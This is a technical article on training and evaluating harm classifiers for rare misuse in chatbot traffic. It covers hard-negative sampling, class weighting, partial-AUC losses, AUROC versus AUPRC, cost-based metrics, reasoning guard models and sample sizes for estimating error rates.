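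If an operator allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, all the false positives come from the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless traffic. Researchers call these examples hard negatives. A random sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges contains only about ten of them, which gives a classifier very little data for learning where the boundary should be.

Wang and colleagues calculated which negatives to keep when developers can't use them all. A preliminary classifier first scores every example. The optimal probability of keeping a negative is proportional to its estimated probability of being positive, multiplied by a measure of how strongly it would affect the fitted weights. That measure can be hard to compute, so they also tested a simpler rule that uses the estimated probability alone.

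This kind of sampling does more than shift every score by the same amount. If $\pi(x)$ is the chance of keeping a harmless exchange with content $x$, the odds of harm among the kept examples are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1}{\pi(x)}$$

Suppose a cookery question has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, and the developers keep 1 in 10,000 harmless questions like it. A chemistry question has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and they keep 1 in 10. In the training sample, both kinds of question have odds of being harmful of about 0.01. A classifier that fitted this sample perfectly would give them the same score, although the chemistry question is a thousand times as likely to be harmful.

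The remedy is to build the sampling rate, $\pi(x)$, into training. If the classifier's logit is $g(x)$, developers compute the training loss from $g(x) - \log \pi(x)$ and use $g(x)$ alone after deployment. An older method weights each kept negative by $1/\pi(x)$. In the example, a single cookery question would have a weight of 10,000, so a few easy examples could dominate training. The log correction adds only 9.2 to that question's logit. Wang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the log correction is at least as precise as weighting.

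The researchers tested the method on more than 300 billion online advertising records, about one in 81 of which showed a click. A neural network turned each record into 256 numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to predict clicks. When the researchers kept between 1% and 5% of the negatives, sampling by score gave a clearly higher AUROC than sampling at random. The advantage narrowed when they kept less than 1%. The best results came from setting a minimum chance of selection, so that the sample still included some easy negatives. Clicks are far more common than serious misuse, so the best mixture for a harm classifier could be quite different.

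Developers can also write hard negatives, such as questions about vaccine production for a classifier that targets biological weapons. Because these questions aren't sampled from real traffic at a known rate, the operator has to set the threshold on live traffic and check that ordinary exchanges still get low scores.

### Why class weights can fade in neural networks

When harmful exchanges appear at their natural rate, very few training batches contain one, and the rest mostly push a neural network's scores down. Balanced batches include harmful examples at every step, which can make training faster or steadier without adding information. This may partly explain why small neural networks gained from rebalancing in the tabular benchmarks when most other classifiers did not.

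Class weights are a less dependable way to get that benefit. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network classified a photograph as a dog. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning.

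Networks trained with different weights even tended to agree on individual photographs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison favors the first group, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each weight, and majority votes vary less than single networks. Still, the weights seem to have mattered little by the end of training.

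The explanation is easiest to see in a linear classifier that separates its training data perfectly. Let $m$ be an example's distance from the boundary on the correct side, and let $k$ be the overall size of the classifier's weights. For an example that the classifier gets right with confidence, the usual logarithmic loss is about $e^{-km}$. Multiplying it by a class weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-km} = e^{-k\left(m - \frac{\log w}{k}\right)}$$

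The class weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $(\log w)/k$. Once the classifier has separated the data, increasing $k$ always reduces the loss further, so $k$ keeps growing and the effect of the class weight shrinks towards zero. The weight of 99,999 needed to balance the invented service's traffic has a logarithm of about 11.5, so it is equivalent to moving an example by 1.15 at $k = 10$, but by only about 0.01 at $k = 1{,}000$.

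This is consistent with the earlier result that class weights raise every log-odds by a constant. That derivation used a group of exchanges that look identical to the classifier but have different labels. A network that can fit every training example separately has no such groups, so the derivation doesn't apply to it. Repeating harmful examples has the same weakness in theory, because copies don't change where the examples lie. Dropping harmless examples can still move the boundary, because some of the dropped examples may have helped determine its position.

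Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect fades, covering both training and performance on new data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can still affect performance when training stops after a finite number of steps, as it always does in practice.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the effect. This fits the explanation above, because the penalty stops $k$ from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also helped, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. With L2 regularisation, however, the effect of a class weight also depends on the strength of the penalty, so a weight of 1,000 no longer means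 simply that a miss counts as much as 1,000 false flags.

Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) finds that class weights have more influence when the loss falls polynomially as confidence rises. If the loss on a confident example is $(km)^{-a}$, multiplying it by $w$ is the same as dividing the distance $m$ by $w^{1/a}$. This holds for any $k$, so the weight still has an effect as $k$ grows.

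Developers who fine-tune a guard model for only a few passes may stop before the loss weights lose their effect. They can check by training with two very different weights and comparing the scores. If the scores barely differ, the weights are having little or no effect, and the developers can try balanced batches or a different set of examples instead.

### Logit adjustment and the final layer

In 2021, Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. Training adds the logarithm of each class's share to that class's logit, and the classifier leaves this term out when it makes predictions. With two classes and a harmful share of $\pi_t$ in the training data, the training score is

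$$\sigma\!\left(g(x) + \log\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}\right)$$

The added term accounts for the rarity of harm, so $g(x)$ can estimate the log of the likelihood ratio. Wang and colleagues' correction for hard negatives uses the same method, but with a different added term for each example.

Logit adjustment should make little difference to a classifier with only two classes. The offset is the same for every exchange, so the classifier's bias term can cancel it, and any benefit must come from how training proceeds. On examples that the network already classifies correctly with confidence, the offset acts almost exactly like a class weight, so its effect fades in the same way. Applying the offset after training is the same as moving the threshold. Logit adjustment could be more useful for a guard model that chooses among many categories of harm, where the offsets keep the model from favoring common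 categories over rare ones.

In 2020, Kang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on data with classes at their natural rates, then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on balanced classes. Features learned at the natural rates worked best in their tests. One likely reason is that the many common examples help a network learn features that are useful for both classes, whereas repeating a few rare examples many times encourages it to memorise them.

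With linear probes, feature learning is already separate from fitting the classifier, since the probes use activations from a chatbot that learned its features from general text. Developers of a guard model could fine-tune it on all their labelled data and then refit the final layer on a different mix. That layer is a logistic regression, so if it has enough harmful examples, changing the mix should mostly raise or lower all its scores together. For a two-class guard model, balancing the data for the final layer is therefore likely to matter less than having good features.

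### Adding content the classifier has not seen

The most direct way to improve detection is to add harmful examples unlike those already in the training set. Developers can write them from a policy, usually with a language model's help, as Anthropic did for its biology classifier. These examples can cover kinds of misuse that no user has yet attempted, and developers can pair them with harmless requests on the same subject so that the classifier has to learn the difference.

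Wang's theory suggests that 10,000 harmful examples should give a tenth of the error that 100 give, but only if they are independent examples of the harm the system will encounter. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 100 requests contain much less information. If a model wrote the examples, the classifier may also learn that model's writing style instead of the harm they describe.

Experiments on detecting AI-written text show that even a large generated dataset can transfer poorly. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained five language models, each with two methods, on about 374,000 human texts and 92,000 AI-written ones. The AI texts came mainly from 11 large models and covered six fields, including news, reviews and student essays. On DACTYL's own main test set, all ten classifiers had an AUROC above 99%.

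Thorat and Caines then tested the classifiers on texts from other datasets. They used a partial AUROC that counts only the part of the curve where the detection rate is at least 40% and the false positive rate is at most 30%. The classifiers scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on DACTYL's own texts, but no higher than 8 on either of two other collections. Thorat and Caines suspect the prompts were partly responsible. Most of DACTYL's AI texts came from prompts that included a human text to imitate, so the classifiers may have learned little about text produced without one.

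Active learning uses the current classifier to choose which new examples from live traffic people should label. In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described a moderation system that did this. It selected some texts at random, some because the classifier gave them high scores, and some because the classifier was uncertain about them.

At the invented service, a labeller finds one harmful case in every 100,000 exchanges when reading at random, but one in about 112 when reading exchanges flagged at the lower threshold. The other 111 or so are also useful for training as hard negatives, which are harmless exchanges close to the boundary that the classifier wrongly flagged.

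Active learning mainly finds harm that the classifier already detects. The ten harmful exchanges the classifier misses each day are among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so finding one by random sampling would take about a million labels. Reading exchanges just below the threshold may turn up some of them, but not those that are disguised in unfamiliar ways and score very low. User reports, red-teaming or a second classifier trained on different data may find these with less effort. Operators should still label some random exchanges, because the log correction can't account for content that had no chance of being selected.

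Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, uses a related method in which its developers search for texts that confuse the detector and retrain it on them. When Thorat and Caines compared nine existing detectors on a stricter partial AUROC, Pangram scored 76 out of 100 and the next best scored 66. Thorat and Caines credit the repeated retraining for Pangram's ability to handle unfamiliar texts. That is plausible, but Pangram has not published full details of its model and training data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its advantage comes from this method.

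### Training for a low false positive rate

Even with good examples, the usual training loss may put effort in the wrong place. It rewards improvements at every level of the score, while an operator with a budget of 0.1% false positives cares only about the small share of harmless exchanges that score highest. Partial-AUC training concentrates on those. It compares each positive example $x_i$ with every negative example $x_j$ and minimises

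$$\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j \exp\frac{\ell\big(h(x_i)-h(x_j)\big)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the score, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows when a positive fails to outscore a negative by enough. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the worst comparisons. Suppose one harmful exchange outscores 999 of 1,000 harmless ones by enough to incur no penalty, but the comparison with the last one has a penalty of 2. The ordinary average penalty is 0.002, so the failure hardly counts. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the expression in the formula is about 1.3. Thorat and Caines used an extended version that also gives more weight to the lowest-scoring positives.

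They compared this loss with the usual cross-entropy loss on the same five models. The table gives the models' partial AUROC, out of 100, both on student essays from outside DACTYL and averaged over all four outside collections.

| Model | Essays, cross-entropy | Essays, partial AUC | Outside average, cross-entropy | Outside average, partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-V3-large | 59.6 | 88.9 | 21.1 | 30.3 |
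| ModernBERT-base | 27.3 | 49.6 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| distilRoBERTa-base | 39.4 | 30.8 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| TinyBERT | 16.4 | 19.2 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| BERT-tiny | 5.2 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

The partial-AUC loss did better on average for four of the five models. Most of the gain for the two largest models came from the essays, and ModernBERT did worse on one of the other collections. On DACTYL's main test set, the two losses performed similarly, except that DeBERTa scored more than two points higher with the partial-AUC loss.

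Some of the improvement may come from balanced batches, smaller steps or longer training rather than from the partial-AUC loss itself. Thorat and Caines used batches that were half positive examples and a lower learning rate with this loss, and four of the five models had already completed their cross-entropy training before training with it. The improvement was also measured over false positive rates of up to 30%, so the gain at 0.1% could be larger or smaller.

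The paper's best-known result is more dramatic, but it compares different models as well as different losses. Thorat and Caines set thresholds on DACTYL's essays and applied them unchanged to the outside essays. With thresholds meant to give a 1% false positive rate, ModernBERT trained with cross-entropy wrongly flagged 93% of human essays, while DeBERTa trained with the partial-AUC loss wrongly flagged 3%, still three times the intended rate. The result is better evidence that carrying a threshold over to new data is dangerous than that the partial-AUC loss improves detection.

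Partial-AUC training also needs hard negatives. A half-positive batch of 64 contains 32 harmless examples. If developers draw those at random, only about one batch in 31 includes an example from the top 0.1% of harmless traffic. Thorat and Caines used software whose designers prove that training converges at any batch size, but convergence can be slow when the relevant examples are so rare. Combining the loss with a training set rich in hard negatives would give the model more to learn from at each step, though developers would then have to account for how they chose those examples.

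## What threshold-independent metrics show and hide

Developers often need to compare classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, and they usually do so with a single number that covers every possible threshold. At the invented service, most of those thresholds would flag far too much traffic to be usable. A classifier can therefore score well overall but perform badly at the few thresholds an operator could use.

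### The two curves and their areas

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate $d$ against the false positive rate $f$ at every threshold. It starts where the system flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. The area under the curve, AUROC, is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate. Researchers usually estimate the area under the curve (AUPRC) by average precision, which is the mean of the precisions measured at the rank of each harmful exchange. If the only three harmful exchanges rank first, fourth and tenth, the precisions are 1, 1/2 and 3/10, so the average precision is 0.6.

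AUROC does not change with the base rate, because neither $d$ nor $f$ does. Precision and AUPRC do change. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on balanced test data and 0.00001 at the invented service. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers on data with 50%, 10% and 1% positives. Each classifier's AUROC stayed constant while its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it did not make the AUPRC values comparable, because the size of the change depends on the classifier. An AUPRC of 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows the test set's base rate.

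Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows which threshold to use or measures calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave both areas unchanged. A system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing.

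McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a formula that makes AUROC easier to interpret:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E_{t}\,[f(t)]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a random harmful exchange and $f(t)$ is the share of harmless exchanges that score above it. An AUROC of 0.95 means a harmful exchange ranks, on average, below 5% of harmless traffic, or 500,000 exchanges a day at the invented service. If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the usable part of the ROC plot is a strip one-thousandth of its width. That strip contributes at most 0.001 to AUROC, even if the classifier catches every harmful exchange at those false positive rates.

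### Two classifiers whose curves cross

Suppose the invented service must choose between two classifiers. The topic classifier detects dangerous subjects. It places all 100 harmful exchanges in the top 10% of traffic, but the order within that 10% is random. The phrase classifier detects openly worded requests for harm. It places 70 of the harmful exchanges in the top 0.1% of traffic, where the order is also random, and spreads the other 30 randomly through the rest of the traffic.

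| | Topic classifier | Phrase classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Harmful exchanges caught per day at a 0.1% false positive rate | 1 | 70 |
| False flags per day at that rate | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught per day at a 10% false positive rate | 100 | 73 |
| False flags per day at that rate | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AUPRC on test data that are half harmful | 0.91 | 0.90 |
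| AUPRC at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0049 |

The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 7.2%. The topic classifier detects more harmful exchanges than the phrase classifier only at higher rates, where the system wrongly flags over 720,000 exchanges a day. An operator who can accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1% should therefore choose the phrase classifier, despite its lower AUROC.

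AUPRC is higher for the phrase classifier at the live base rate but higher for the topic classifier on balanced data. A developer who calculated AUPRC on a typical benchmark could make the same mistake as one who relied on AUROC.

The topic classifier could still be the better choice for catastrophic harms. At a 10% false positive rate, it catches 30 more harmful exchanges a day than the phrase classifier does at 0.1%, but it also adds 990,000 false flags. That is worthwhile if missing one harmful exchange is worse than raising 33,000 false flags.

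### The dispute over AUPRC

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the best-known case for precision-recall plots. One of its simulated classifiers wrongly flagged 16% of negatives when it detected half of the positives. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, about three-quarters of its flags were correct. With 10,000 negatives instead, only about a quarter were. The ROC plot looked the same in both cases, so a reader could easily miss the drop in precision. At the invented service, a classifier with those same rates would make 50 correct flags and 1.6 million false ones a day.

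They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, but different AUPRCs, because one ranked many more positives near the top. Based on the simulated score distributions, that classifier would detect about 18% of positives at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the other about 0.4%.

The two metrics can also disagree on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared programs that search for the genes of small RNA molecules, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, at 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had an AUPRC of 0.106, about twice RNAmicro's 0.054.

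McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They show that

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E_{t}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{r(t)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate and $r(t)$ is the flag rate at threshold $t$. Dividing by the flag rate gives errors near the top of the ranking more weight, and it does so whether or not positives are rare.

Swapping a harmful exchange with the harmless one ranked just above it corrects one mistake. At the invented service, any such swap raises AUROC by about one-billionth, but the effect on average precision depends on rank. Moving the highest-ranked harmful exchange from second place to first raises average precision by 0.005. Moving the 90th harmful exchange from rank 10,090 to rank 10,089 raises it by about 0.000000009, roughly half a million times less.

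McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on what the classifier is for. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the main concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed positives are worse, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how much harm each kind of error does.

Their argument shows that AUPRC isn't automatically better, but it supports AUROC less strongly. A swap changes what the system flags only if it moves an exchange across the threshold. AUPRC gives the most weight to the first few ranks, which almost any threshold would flag, while AUROC gives most of its weight to comparisons with harmless exchanges that no practical threshold would flag. An operator with a threshold near rank 10,000 needs to know what happens around that rank, and neither metric concentrates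 there.

AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are more common. In simulations by McDermott and colleagues, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Choosing changes that raised AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the first group, and in one version worsened the ranking within the second. Choosing by AUROC improved both. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew as the rates moved apart. Using AUPRC to choose a classifier that covers both insults and nerve agents could similarly favour better detection of insults at the expense of the rarer and graver harm.

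Richardson and colleagues reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier that an ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from $d$ and $f$. In their example, precision at one point on the curve is 87% when 10% of cases are positive and 39% when 1% are. If 1 in 100,000 cases were positive, precision at the same point would be about 0.06%. They also show that the area under the part of the curve with low false positive rates distinguishes classifiers whose curves cross, and that this area doesn't depend on the base rate.

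This answers the objection to ROC curves but not the objection to AUROC, which discards the information about each point. Precision-recall plots also save readers a calculation that many would not do. Much of the disagreement comes from treating plots and summary numbers as if they had the same purpose, when plots are for people to read and developers use the numbers to choose a model.

*Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on methods that predict missing connections in networks, defends AUPRC as the first choice. It reports that AUPRC and AUROC rank the methods considerably differently when there are ten negatives per positive. That is a good reason to test at a realistic base rate, but it doesn't show which metric is right. Guéneau and colleagues reject both metrics because neither caps the share of flags that are wrong. AUPRC instead fixes the detection rate and measures that share. Such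 a cap matters mainly when people review the flags.

Papers often claim that rare classes call for AUPRC without citing adequate support. McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as having demonstrated it.

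### Metrics for a known budget or cost

An operator who has set a limit on the false positive rate can compare classifiers by their detection rates at that limit. This assumes the limit won't change much, since two classifiers may rank differently at 0.1% than at 1%. The estimated detection rates are also unstable when the test set contains few harmless examples.

Partial AUC averages the detection rate over a range of false positive rates, so it depends less on any one budget. It weights every rate in the range equally, so the choice of upper limit can determine which classifier scores higher. With a limit of 0.1%, the phrase classifier's average detection rate is 35% and the topic classifier's is 0.5%. With a limit of 10%, the phrase classifier still leads, 71% to 50%. With a limit of 30%, which Thorat and Caines used for detectors of AI-written text, the topic classifier leads, 83% to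 74%.

Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUC because a fixed limit on one error rate can imply very different costs, depending on the base rate and the other error rate. They prefer net benefit, which states the costs openly:

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi d - (1-\pi)\,f \times \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability threshold determined by how bad a miss is relative to a false flag. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the last factor is 1/1,000, so every 1,000 false flags cancel out one catch. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the phrase classifier has a daily net benefit of 70 − 10, or 60 catches. At a 10% false positive rate, the topic classifier has a net benefit of 100 − 1,000, or −900, which is much worse than flagging nothing.

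A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be little better than a simple policy such as flagging everything or nothing. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 patients. Its AUROC was 0.91. At the recommended threshold of 10%, it correctly selected 414 patients for advanced surgery and wrongly selected 164. A 10% threshold implies that the harm of nine unnecessary operations equals the benefit of one necessary operation, so the net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Operating on everyone would have scored 0.43, because 49% of the tumours were malignant.

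Net benefit requires the operator to know the live base rate and the relative misclassification costs. It also penalises poor calibration, because it applies the threshold that those costs imply. Expected cost instead uses whichever threshold minimised that cost on the test data. For ADNEX that was 6%, which fits the model's tendency to underestimate risk.

Cost curves show the result for many base rates and cost ratios at once. The horizontal axis combines the two, and the vertical axis shows the resulting cost:

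$$x = \frac{\pi C_{FN}}{\pi C_{FN} + (1-\pi)C_{FP}}, \qquad y = (1-d)\,x + f\,(1-x)$$

Each threshold produces a straight line, and the lowest line at a given $x$ marks the option with the lowest cost. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the invented service has an $x$ of about 0.01. Flagging nothing costs 0.0099 there, while the phrase classifier at a 0.1% false positive rate costs 0.0040. The topic classifier has the lower cost once $x$ passes about 0.25, where one miss costs as much as 33,000 false flags. People who disagree about costs can therefore see whether their disagreement affects the choice. They still have to agree that each classifier's error rates will stay the same in live traffic.

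### Log loss, the Brier score and Hand's objection

Log loss and the Brier score measure the quality of probabilities. For an exchange with score $s$, the Brier score adds $(1-s)^2$ if the exchange is harmful and $s^2$ if it is harmless. Log loss adds $-\log s$ or $-\log(1-s)$, respectively. Both are proper scores, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best average score. Both depend on ranking and calibration together, and they reflect live performance only if the test data have the same base rate as live traffic.

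Log loss and the Brier score can give very different impressions of a classifier when harm is rare. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 50,000 of the day's exchanges a probability of 0.001, and 50 of these are harmful. The other 50 harmful exchanges are in the remaining traffic, where each exchange gets a probability of about 0.000005. The classifier has placed half of the harmful exchanges in 0.5% of traffic. Compared with scoring every exchange at the base rate, it lowers log loss by about 16% but the Brier score by only 0.05%.

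The difference comes from how each metric weights possible thresholds. Let $t$ be a probability threshold at which a miss costs $1-t$ and a false flag costs $t$. The system misses a harmful exchange with score $s$ at every threshold above $s$. Adding up the cost of those misses gives

$$\int_s^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-s)^2, \qquad \int_s^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = -\log s$$

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those below 0.01 account for only 1% of the total weight. Log loss weights thresholds by $1/(t(1-t))$, which gives those between 0.0001 and 0.001 about as much total weight as those between 0.001 and 0.01. Log loss is therefore more useful for rare harms, but a few very confident errors can dominate the result, and a single harmful exchange with a score of exactly 0 makes it infinite.

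In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that AUROC also amounts to an average of costs, if the operator always uses the best threshold for each cost ratio. He objected that the weights in this average depend on the classifier's scores. For the topic classifier, 90% of the weight falls on the case where a miss is infinitely worse than a false flag. For the phrase classifier, 99.9% falls on the case where a miss is about 333,000 times as bad as a false flag. But how much worse a miss is than a false flag depends on the service, so it shouldn't change with the classifier. Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier, though someone has to choose them.

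Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC as a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes, which isn't meant to reflect how serious different errors are. This interpretation weakens Hand's objection, but it also means that a high AUROC doesn't show that the classifier is worth using.

### Reasoning and strict false positive rates

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor*, by researchers mostly at Apple, tests whether this helps at low false positive rates. They ran models with and without reasoning and used the probability of the verdict word as the score. The models included general-purpose Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1) and several fine-tuned classifiers.

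The researchers studied two tasks. One was judging whether requests and replies were safe, using public datasets such as ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and BeaverTails. The other was detecting answers that a source document did not support, using the six datasets in HaluBench. The table gives averages for a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on safety data and for Lynx-8B, which developers had fine-tuned to detect unsupported answers.

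| | Safety model, no reasoning | Safety model, reasoning | Lynx-8B, no reasoning | Lynx-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| Detection at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Detection at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of both the safety model and Lynx-8B but lowered their detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. A developer comparing AUROC would have noticed the problem with the safety model but not with Lynx-8B, whose ROC curves with and without reasoning cross at a false positive rate between 3% and 5%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the safety model detected 19.8% of unsafe content without reasoning and only 3.7% with it.

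The researchers trace the loss to overconfidence. As a model reasoned its way to a wrong verdict, the probability it gave that verdict tended to rise. In one example, the probability it gave to a harmless request being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. False positives like this get some of the highest scores, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many correct detections.

Reasoning did help on some datasets. On questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's detection of unsupported answers from 26.6% to 70.6% at a 1% false positive rate. The model wrongly flagged few supported answers on that dataset, so fewer of them scored as high as the unsupported answers it correctly flagged.

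A model's stated confidence works less well as a score than the probability of its verdict. The researchers asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 when judging safety, and compared those numbers with the verdict probabilities from the same prompts, both at a 1% false positive rate. Without reasoning, stated confidence detected 10.0% of unsafe content and verdict probabilities detected 30.6%. With reasoning, the rates were 15.5% and 16.8%, and stated confidence detected nothing on four of the nine datasets. The two scores ranked examples similarly overall, but the researchers suspect that stated confidence takes too few distinct values to set a strict threshold.

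Telling a model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain was more useful. On ToxicChat, this raised detection with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, but the models generally still did better at this strict rate without reasoning. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well for detecting unsupported answers. On the safety datasets, however, the general-purpose Qwen 32B model still detected slightly more at that rate without reasoning than with the averaged scores.

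### A guard with near-perfect average precision

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, by using it to screen requests to a small language model. The 970 test prompts included 520 harmful ones from the AdvBench dataset and 200 from the XSTest dataset. The other 250 were harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

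Jev's average precision was 0.997. Random scores would have reached 0.742, because 74% of the prompts were harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts but also 24 of the 250 harmless ones, so its false positive rate was 9.6% despite its near-perfect average precision.

F1 for Jev's verdicts peaked at 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. An operator who can accept refusals on only 4% of the harmless prompts would instead need a threshold of 0.765, at which the whole system answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts. If refusals on 10% were acceptable, a threshold of 0.51 would reduce the share of harmful prompts answered to 2.4%. Maximizing F1 finds neither threshold because F1 includes no limit on refusals. Some answers to harmful prompts were also safe, including 6 of the 40 that a researcher read from the unscreened model.

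Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a version that passed prompts scoring below 0.3, blocked those scoring 0.9 or more, and checked the model's reply to the rest. It refused 4.0% of harmless prompts and answered 5.6% of harmful ones, so the single threshold of 0.765 was slightly better. Retuning all the thresholds reduced the share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9% at the same refusal rate, but only on the prompts used for tuning. On held-out prompts, policies tuned to a 10% refusal limit refused 14%, and checking replies gave no advantage.

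The next table applies Jev's error rates on these prompts to the invented service.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 960,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 92 | 40,000 | 0.23% |

The estimates of false flags are probably too high, because most ordinary requests look much less dangerous than XSTest's harmless prompts, but the test set can't be used to measure how much too high. At the threshold of 0.9, the estimate of 40,000 false flags a day rests on one blocked prompt. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the smallest nonzero false positive rate it can measure is 0.4%, four times the rate in the running example.

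Even if the classifier reached a precision of 0.997 on these prompts at some threshold, its precision on live traffic could be far lower. A precision of 0.997 here corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 115. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same ratio gives a precision of about 0.1%.

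## Measuring error rates when harmful cases are few

Checking a false positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of harmless examples, far more than the 250 in XSTest. An operator can collect these easily, because almost any live exchange will do. Harmful examples are scarce, so estimates of the detection rate are usually much less precise. It is hardest to measure how many harmful exchanges the classifier misses in live traffic.

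### How many examples a test needs

If a classifier's true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent harmless exchanges is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a classifier raises no false flags in n exchanges, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-flag rate is about 3/n. Zero false flags in 250 exchanges therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1.2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 exchanges without a false flag, and showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000.

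A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of flagging at least one of 2,995 harmless exchanges. With one false flag, the operator needs about 4,700 exchanges in total to certify that the rate is at most 0.1%.

Estimating the false-flag rate takes more data than putting an upper bound on it. The relative standard error, the typical error as a share of the rate, is about $1/\sqrt{nf}$. Since $nf$ is the expected number of false flags, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 of them. This takes 100,000 harmless exchanges if the rate is 0.1%, or a million if it is 0.01%.

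The operator can often estimate the false positive rate without labelling, because it almost equals the flag rate when harm is rare. At the invented service's lower threshold, counting every flag as false would overstate the false positive rate by only about 1%. At much stricter thresholds, harmful exchanges can make up a large share of the flags, so someone has to read the flagged exchanges.

There is no such shortcut for the detection rate. If a classifier catches 45 of 50 harmful test cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 78% to 97%, so at the hypothetical service it might miss 3 to 22 harmful exchanges a day. Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to about 87% to 92%, but only if the 500 cases are reasonably independent, not ten rewordings of each of 50 requests.

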